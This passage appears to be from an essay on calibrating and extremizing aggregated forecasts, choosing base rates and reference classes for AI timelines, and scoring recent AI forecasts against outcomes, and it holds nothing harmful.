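| 31–59 days | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| 60 days or more | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| All questions | 0.089 | 0.082 |

The overall improvement of 0.007 is about 8% of the error. In the same study, a more flexible version of the model was well calibrated on the questions used to fit it but overconfident on new ones. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises a similar worry about extremizing in general, since researchers can adjust the extremizing factor until it fits past data well.

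Satopää, Jensen and colleagues point out that an average of calibrated forecasts is necessarily underconfident, and that even overconfident people can produce an underconfident average. So the fact that extremizing works for crowds doesn't show that the individual forecasters were underconfident, and it isn't a reason to extremize one person's forecast.

#### Away from the base rate or away from 50%

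Most extremizing methods push forecasts away from 50%, but Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that they should push away from the base rate. They give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

Suppose the base rate of rain is 10% and several forecasters with separate information all say 30%. Multiplying the forecast's log-odds distance from the base rate by 1.5 gives 46%. Multiplying its log-odds distance from 50% by 1.5 gives 22%, which treats their evidence for rain as evidence against it. Extremizing a forecast away from 50% can therefore shrink it toward the base rate when the event is rare.

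Theoretical work supports using the base rate. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) compares ways of combining forecasts when each extra expert adds less new information than the one before. Averaging guarantees better results than trusting an expert chosen at random, and moving the average away from the prior by a constant factor improves the guarantee substantially. Satopää and Ungar (2015) similarly conclude that weighted averages of forecasts of quantities need to move away from the overall mean.

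#### When forecasters share information

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. For k equally well-informed, calibrated experts, Lichtendahl and colleagues derive a factor of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the experts' information. The factor applies to the distance from the base rate on a scale of evidence, and converting back to a probability involves a further adjustment. For ten experts it is 10 if their information is unrelated, 1.8 if ρ is 0.5, and 1.1 if ρ is 0.9. People who forecast AI progress from the same few charts would have a high ρ, so their agreement should add little confidence.

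When forecasters share information, their average can even be too bold. In one of Lichtendahl and colleagues' examples, two experts forecast whether a borrower will default. Each has seen how two past loans turned out, and one of those loans is the same for both. They start from 50%, as if they had already seen one default and one repayment. The first saw two defaults and forecasts 75% (three defaults out of four). The second saw the shared default and one repayment and forecasts 50%. Their average is 62.5%. Together they have seen only three loans, two of which defaulted, so the right forecast is 3/5, or 60%, slightly closer to the base rate.

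*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* reports that the best combination of forecasts was less extreme than their average in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. This happened much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it.

#### Shrinking and extremizing together

The regression slope determines which correction a set of forecasts needs, whether they come from one person, a crowd or a market. The forecasts should move toward the base rate if the slope is below 1 and away from it if the slope is above 1. The case for changing them is weak if the slope is near 1, or if the standard error is too large to tell whether the slope differs from 1.

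A long-range forecast by a crowd may need both shrinking toward the base rate and extremizing away from it. Lichtendahl and colleagues' results still hold for badly calibrated experts if the listener recalibrates each expert's forecast before combining them. For example, ten people's five-year forecasts might each need a weight of 0.6, with a correlation of 0.5 between their information. Shrinking by 0.6 and then extremizing by 1.8 multiplies the average forecast's distance from the base rate by about 1.1, so the listener could leave the plain average almost as it is.

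Longer horizons probably favor shrinkage over extremizing. The weight for individuals falls, and people with little specific evidence about a distant year tend to rely on the same general knowledge, which raises ρ. Tetlock's data fit this pattern: extremizing helped at 5 and 10 years, but a simple average was slightly better at 25. The tournament data can't show at what horizon the change happens, because none of the 166 questions stayed open for more than 418 days.

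## Choosing the base rate for a forecast about AI

A shrunk forecast depends on the base rate as much as on the weight. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as people can, will arrive by 2040. With a base rate of 16% and a weight of 0.5 on the forecaster's estimate, applied on the log-odds scale, the 80% becomes 47%. Changing the weight to 0.25 or 0.75 gives 29% or 65%. Keeping the weight at 0.5 but changing the base rate to 4% or 50% gives 29% or 67%.

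People can defend all three of these base rates for AGI. Other questions about AI are easier, because years of measurements provide a default.

### Quantities that follow a trend

Training compute (the number of calculations that go into training an AI system), benchmark scores and METR time horizons have all risen for years. The default forecast for such a quantity is that the trend continues, with a margin of error that widens over time. Someone who forecasts today's level for 2030 is predicting that the trend will suddenly stop.

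Some quantities need a change of scale first. A benchmark score that rises from 20% to 50% in a year can't keep gaining 30 points a year, because it would pass 100% two years later. Repeating the first year's gain on the log-odds scale gives 80% and then 94%.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend forecasts on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. Starting from various past years, they averaged the yearly changes in the logarithm of each technology's cost over the previous m years and extended that average forward. Using five past changes each time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead and compared them with the actual costs. If costs follow a random walk with drift, the formula given earlier makes the expected squared error at a horizon of τ years proportional to τ + τ²/m. At ten years, this error is at least 30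 times the variance of a single year's shock with five past changes, and about 16 times with 16. The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the formula fitted well at nearly every horizon.

Farmer and Lafond forecast the cost of solar panels by extending its past trend. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and over the previous 33 years the logarithm of the cost had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, with yearly shocks that had a standard deviation of 0.15. Extending the trend for 17 years gives a median of about $0.15 per watt in 2030. If the shocks are independent, the error in the forecast of the log cost has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76, which implies a 1% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in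 2013. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises the standard deviation to 1.03 and the chance to 5%, the figure that Farmer and Lafond published.

The test has a selection bias that also affects forecasts about AI. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their full record, but no forecaster could have known at the start which ones those would be. People likewise plot the AI benchmarks that have shown rapid progress and forget the others. Even among the remaining 53 technologies, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than the trend.

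The method also gives a rough forecast for METR time horizons. METR (2026) re-estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon with a larger set of tasks and got 320 minutes. It also estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019. At that pace, the longest time horizon three years later would be about 260 hours, or a month and a half of full-time work.

The forecaster can estimate the margin of error from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, and their fitted line implies a yearly shock of about 1.0 on the log scale for a trend as steep as METR's. With seven years of data, the standard deviation at three years is then √(3 + 9/7), or 2.1, which is a factor of eight in either direction. The forecast is 260 hours, with about a two-thirds chance that the true figure falls between 30 and 2,000. That range may be too wide,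 because METR describes its trend as smooth and none of the 53 technologies they studied improved as fast.

#### Which part of the past to extend

METR's doubling time depends heavily on where the data start. The table extends each version of the trend from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

| Start of the data | Doubling time | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 260 hours |
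| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 1,800 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 27,000 hours |

The fastest and slowest versions differ by a factor of five after one year and about 100 after three years. The last figure, 27,000 hours, is more than 13 years of full-time work.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used more past years, which favours using the longest record. But a long record helps only if the process has stayed the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change by fitting eight types of curve to four measures of AI progress. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the predictions for the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Three of the four measures had sped up, including METR time horizons. The best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to "reasoning" models, which work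 through a problem at length before answering, and to older models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as older ones.

The acceleration may not extend to everything AI does. Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two of those three cover programming or mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results, and the third is a broad index. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI also could not settle on a growth rate, because several curves predicted almost equally well. Its main comparison covered predictions only six months ahead, which is too short to show which curve will hold in 2035.

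METR's choice of tasks also affects the trend. When it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some past doublings represent less progress than others.

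Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law for trends that no one understands. This rule of thumb says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under it, a trend that has lasted n years has an m/(n + m) chance of ending within the next m years. AI progress since 2019 had lasted about seven years when METR published these figures, so its chance of ending within two years was 2/9, or about 22%. The faster trend since 2024 was only about two years old, so its chance was about 50%.

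A forecaster could therefore use Lindy's law to combine the long and short records, extending the fast trend for two more years, as long as it had already lasted, and then returning to the 196-day pace. This gives about 5,700 hours three years after Claude Opus 4.5, between the table's extremes. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a specific reason to expect such a slowdown. Companies have been using a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, and that share can't keep growing forever.

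Fitting a curve that levels off is riskier than it looks. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and placed its midpoint in June 2025, but said a plateau was not certain. On the day the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the exponential trend, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). METR doesn't use such curves because the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in early data can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

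#### What happens if compute slows down

A forecaster who knows what drives a trend can make a better forecast than one who only extends it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that time horizons depend on training compute and algorithm quality, and that improving algorithms takes experiments that also need compute. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, their model implies that the two growth rates are proportional. If the growth rate of compute halves, the model's doubling time for time horizons rises from seven months to 14.

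OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute growth will slow around 2028. Using those projections, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that AI systems will reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, four years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend would give. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for more distant milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown.

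The evidence for proportionality is thin. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. The proportionality follows from an assumption that time horizons grew at a constant rate, but METR has found that they have doubled faster since 2024. The forecasting model also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up AI research without any extra compute, so people who expect one would consider the 2033 date far too late.

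### Events that happen once

AGI has no trend of its own, because it has either arrived or it hasn't. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed a base rate for such events in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century. If something hasn't happened in n tries, the rule puts the chance that it happens on the next try at 1/(n + 2).

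For AGI the rule has an absurd consequence. Before the first try it gives a 50% chance, so researchers who started work on AI in 1956 should have expected an even chance of AGI within a year. Davidson's generalised rule lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance, p:

chance of success in the next year = 1 / (n + 1/p)

A first-year chance of 1 in 300 is like having seen one success in 300 imaginary tries. Each year without AGI adds one failed try. If 2026 ends without a system that meets the definition, there will have been 70 such years, and the chance for 2027 will be 1 in 370.

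The chance of no AGI from 2027 to 2040 is the product of 14 yearly chances:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 382/383 = 369/383 = 96.3%

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which gives a 3.7% chance of AGI by 2040. More generally, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(n + 1/p − 1 + m). Setting p to 1 gives Lindy's law, and setting it to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule, which would put the chance by 2040 at 16%.

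Davidson chose 1 in 300 after looking at reference classes such as famous mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that a whole field was trying to build. He considered values from 1 in 1,000, which would give 1.3% by 2040, to 1 in 100, which would give 7.7%. The starting date matters much less. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, gives 4.3%.

#### Counting effort instead of years

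The calculation treats 1960 and 2030 as equally good chances to invent AGI, although far more people and machines will be working on it in 2030. An alternative is to count each 1% rise in the total research effort so far as one try. If that total is now growing three times as fast in percentage terms as it has on average since 1956, each coming year counts as three past years. The 14 years to 2040 then count as 42, and the chance of AGI by 2040 rises to 42/(369 + 42), or 10%. If effort is measured by compute, and its growth makes each coming year count as five past ones, the chance is 16%.

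Davidson's own estimates also varied with what he counted. Given that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020, his central estimates of its probability by 2036 were about 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers and 15% when he counted compute. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100.

By design, these figures don't account for what AI systems can do, so someone who has seen the systems of 2026 would need to update them before using them as forecasts. They show how much evidence a confident forecast needs. A 3.7% chance is odds of 1 to 26, so a forecaster who says 50% is claiming evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 26. Starting from the compute-based 16%, the evidence needs to multiply the odds by only about five. The rapid progress since 2020 may well be that strong, but a forecaster who counts compute growth in the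 base rate shouldn't count it again as evidence.

### Economic effects

For claims about economic growth, the usual starting point is the average growth rate, because unusually fast growth tends not to last. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers warned against assuming that China and India would keep growing rapidly. They found that a country's growth in one decade only weakly predicts its growth in the next. Periods of growth above 6% a year had typically lasted about nine years, after which growth slowed to near the world average.

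Suppose a country has grown by 8% a year for a decade, average growth is 2%, and 30% of any departure from that average persists into the next decade. The forecast is then 3.8% a year for the next ten years and about 2.5% for the ten after that. After 20 years the economy would be 1.9 times its starting size, compared with 4.7 times if growth stayed at 8%. The same adjustment toward the average should apply to a forecast that AI will raise growth to 10% a year and keep it there.

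People who expect AI to transform the economy reply that the average growth rate has changed before. Growth was close to zero for most of history and rose after the Industrial Revolution, so a forecaster in 1800 who moved their estimate toward the old average would have underestimated growth for the next two centuries. A base rate for growth should therefore include some chance of a lasting change in the rate.

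#### Erdil's case for long timelines

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, applied the same reasoning to the AI industry to estimate when AI would be able to do all work that people can do remotely. He estimated that the world's wages for such work were about $20 trillion a year and asked when NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that run AI, would have revenue that large. If its revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven to eight years.

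Erdil didn't expect that rate to last. The total revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but growth slowed tenfold when the dotcom boom ended. NVIDIA's revenue had risen by about the same dollar amount each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was already falling. Extending this straight line gives a date centuries away, which Erdil thought was too pessimistic. He settled on a path where the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, and on a median of about 20 years. He gave a 30% chance to ten years or less.

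A simplified version of Erdil's calculation suggests that the exact 30% matters, although he writes that it doesn't, because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. Going from about $160 billion a year to $20 trillion takes seven doublings, and the table assumes that the first takes one year.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years to complete seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
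| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% | 127 |

A mild slowdown adds only a few years, so the conclusion depends on how closely AI resembles industries that slowed sharply. Recently, AI revenue growth has sped up. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's increasing share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth would have sped up even if neither company grew faster than before.

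Erdil supports his date with a separate calculation about hardware. He thinks AI systems will at first need at least as much computing power as the people they replace. If current trends in chip prices continue, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years. That estimate depends on a rough guess about the brain, and Erdil acknowledges that AI may use its computing power more or less efficiently than people do.

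### The dispute over reference classes

People who extrapolate AI capabilities reach much earlier dates than Erdil. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from METR's suggestion that AI could transform the economy once its time horizon reaches one month of work. The trend from 2019 to 2025 reaches that point in 2030, and the trend from 2024 to 2025 reaches it in 2027. The group also gives weight to the idea that each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, because an AI system that can plan a year-long project needs few new skills for a ten-year one. Nguyen and Fithian's results don't support this for METR's existing tasks, where difficulty beyond 30 minutes rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, but they didn't test tasks lasting months.

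Erdil objects that no one knows which trend leads to the event in question. No benchmark measures whether AI can do all remote work. The share of US income that goes to workers is more closely related to the question, and extending its trend would give a date a century or more away.

The AI Futures Project's method has the same gap between its trend and its event. To forecast when AI would match the best human programmers, the group asked experts what METR time horizon that would take. One expert's 80% range ran from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. That is a difference of eight doublings, or about four years if time horizons double every 196 days. The link between a software trend and the rest of the economy is even weaker. METR found that time horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If both grow at the 196-day pace, AI will reach a given time horizon on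 visual tasks roughly three to four years later than on software.

Depending on the reference class, a forecaster in 2025 could get 2027, 2030, 2033, 2045 or some time next century. Part of this spread comes from forecasting different events, since a one-month time horizon in software is much easier to reach than automation of all remote work. But most of it comes from the choice of class, so critics can charge that forecasters pick the class that gives the date they already believe. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to its forecasting model moved its median date for full automation of coding by three to five years, more than all the new evidence had.

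Small changes in wording can produce very different answers. Convergence Analysis's 2024 review of AI forecasts describes a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was more than 60 years later.

Agreement between trends doesn't settle which base rate to use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that confidence should increase when independent trends in compute, benchmarks and time horizons point the same way, but these trends may not be independent, since growth in compute probably drives all of them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found this problem in technology costs, where forecasts that extended costs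 over time and forecasts based on total production usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

No rule determines the right reference class for a single event, but forecasters can make the choice harder to manipulate. They can name the class before working out what date it gives, and they can test it on past forecasts, as Farmer and Lafond did for costs and Epoch AI did for capability trends. They should also report the answers from the classes they rejected.

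### Mixing several classes

A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes can use several. One way is to estimate each part of the forecast from a class with enough data for it. Farmer and Lafond estimated each technology's trend from its own record, but they used all the technologies together to estimate how strongly good and bad years come in runs, because a single record was too short to show this. The METR forecast above took the size of its shocks from another class in the same way.

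Another method is to weight each class and average the probabilities. This suits a forecaster who thinks one class is right but doesn't know which. In the table below, the event is that AI can do all remote work. The figures for the capability trend are invented for illustration. For the slowing industry, 30% by 2035 and 50% by 2045 are Erdil's 2025 estimates, and the other two figures are guesses. The yearly count uses a first-year chance of 1 in 300 and treats the event as if it were AGI.

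| Reference class | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trend | 50% | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| Industry growth that slows | 10% | 30% | 50% | 85% |
| Yearly count since 1956 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| Equal weights | 20% | 36% | 48% | 67% |
| Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% | 33% | 54% | 69% | 86% |

The weights in the last row could be based on how well each class predicted past progress. Suppose the recent pace of AI progress had a 60% chance if the first class was right, 30% if the second was, and 10% if the third was. Starting from equal weights, Bayes' rule gives 60%, 30% and 10%, and the median date moves from around 2050 to about 2034. These chances have to come from what each class implied before the progress happened, because a forecaster who assigns them afterwards can produce any weights they like.

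### Why the distribution should be broad

Weighting the reference classes equally gives a one-in-five chance that the event happens by 2030 and a one-in-three chance that it doesn't happen this century. No single class gives a distribution that wide. Well-informed people disagree about which class is right, and a forecaster who adopts one narrow set of dates is assuming that all the others are wrong.

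Many forecasters already think a wide range of dates is plausible, which is hard to see when they give a single date. The AI Futures Project's most likely year for AI to match the best programmers was 2027, but its two main forecasters had medians of October 2027 and December 2028, and three forecasters from another company averaged January 2032. The most likely year comes before the median because the event could happen only a few years earlier than expected but many decades later. Someone who reads "2027" as a prediction may conclude in 2028 that the whole approach has failed, even though the forecasters thought a later date quite likely.

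Some years in a broad distribution can be much more likely than others. In the equal-weights row, 2027 to 2030 gets a 20% chance, or about five percentage points a year, while 2046 to 2100 gets 19%, or about a third of a point a year. A government that prepares only for the 2040s because experts can't rule them out would be ignoring the most likely years.

The same numbers are also a reason not to plan only for the next few years. If a project such as training new researchers takes until the end of 2030 to produce results and is useless after the event, it would be too late in one case out of five, so it keeps about four fifths of its expected value. With the weights in the last row, it keeps about two thirds. Some people would still put more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for them. That is a reason to prepare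 more for 2030, but it doesn't make 2030 more likely.

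## How recent forecasts of AI progress scored

Many forecasts of AI progress one to three years ahead have resolved, so we can test whether moving them toward a base rate would have made them more accurate. No one can yet do this for forecasts about the 2040s.

### One year ahead

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast where AI would stand a year later, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and few other groups expected AI to advance faster. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

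| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
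| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The announcement raised the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 72% and the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and the table uses the later figures. The overall FrontierMath forecast was close to the eventual score because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

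The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Some respondents wrote that the tasks looked hard, but did not extend the past trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a system that is good at these tasks might also be good at real attacks. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Some respondents forecast close to 90%, reasoning that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve.

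Respondents underestimated the three companies' combined revenue by a factor of 1.9, and about half of that error (on a log scale) came from an outdated starting figure. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the companies' combined revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold from $6.4 billion.

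Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the correct answer. Across the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it, from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. So the people who gave ranges were close to calibrated on average, although seven questions are too few to say much about how they would do in another year.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time.

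Predictions that a specific event will happen within a year tend to fail because the event happens later. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions in each edition and grades them in the next. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. It graded this prediction a miss, but it came true later. Predictions about companies and products did best, and those about geopolitics and investment did worst. The predictions don't include probabilities, so no one can calculate a skill score for them.

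### One to two years ahead

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected monthly forecasts since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* lists its members as 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the American public, and over 300 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. The experts expected faster progress than the public did, and superforecasters usually agreed with the experts or expected somewhat slower progress.

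The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened over 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
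| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about both benchmarks than most of the panel, so most panelists missed by even more. He expected scores on FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030. The forecast for AI-assisted work implied almost no change, since the share was already 4.1% in November 2024. Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months.

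The panel's forecasts of METR time horizons stayed close to the older trend. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The longest until then was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

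If the 1.5-hour time horizon had doubled every 196 days, METR's long-run rate, it would have reached 3.7 hours by the end of December, close to the panel's medians. At the 131-day doubling time since 2023, it would have reached 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six, and at the 89-day doubling time since 2024, about 11 hours. METR measured these doubling times at a 50% success rate, so the comparison assumes that both time horizons grow at the same pace.

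Experts expected a sharper slowdown later on. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Even if the horizon doubled only every 196 days, it would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by August 2027. Shifting their longer-range forecasts toward slower progress may turn out to be right, but the experts had no measured slowdown to base it on.

#### The scenario *AI 2027*

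The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with dated predictions for many quantities. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 0.5 means reality took twice as long as the scenario to reach the same point. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted that a leading company would reach $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, which is a pace of about a third.

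Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 0.65 times the predicted pace overall, or 0.75 when they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, with OpenAI at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. SWE-bench Verified was behind, with a best score of 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, because the originally published forecast curve contained an error.

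In July 2026 the group raised its overall estimate to about 0.75, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then put it at 0.7 to 0.9. Part of that rise could come from the later estimate leaving out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slow. The group's largest error was about public attention to AI, which had barely risen on the survey measure it chose.

The scenario therefore overestimated the overall pace of progress, while nearly every other group underestimated it. But it forecast that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. The scenario used its authors' most likely dates rather than their medians. Lifland's median for its main coding milestone was 2030, about three years later than the scenario's date.

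### About three years ahead

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The table gives the average probabilities each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

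| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The average log score on these four outcomes was 2.6 for superforecasters and 1.6 for domain experts. Someone who gave each outcome 50% would have scored 0.69.

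The experts may have done better on AI partly because they were more optimistic about technology in general. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

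#### Why simple baselines won

Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a no-change baseline or a trend baseline, even though they underestimated AI. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI breakthroughs. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which a no-change baseline gets right, or slow-moving quantities, which a trend baseline predicts well. The no-change baseline also had an advantage on carbon capture, where almost nothing changed.

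An average score can hide a few large misses. In a simplified example with 38 yes-or-no questions, four are about AI advances that happen and 34 are about other events that don't. A forecaster who gives every event a 25% chance gets a Brier score of 0.56 on each AI question and 0.06 on each of the others, or 4.4 in total. A baseline that gives every event a 0% chance scores 1 on each AI question and 0 on the others, or 4 in total. The forecaster does much better on the AI questions but worse overall.

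Individuals also make idiosyncratic errors that a fixed rule doesn't. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts removed many of these errors and improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change baseline, but no evidence that they beat the trend baseline.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

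If the yearly chance of a solution is constant, a median of 30 years implies about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. Researchers who expected the yearly chance to rise over time would have given a lower figure. A solution in September 2026 would therefore be a large surprise.

Other forecasters did little better. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, or about 6% a year. According to Alexander, in summer 2026, shortly before the Navier–Stokes result, top forecasters still gave only a 5% chance for that year.

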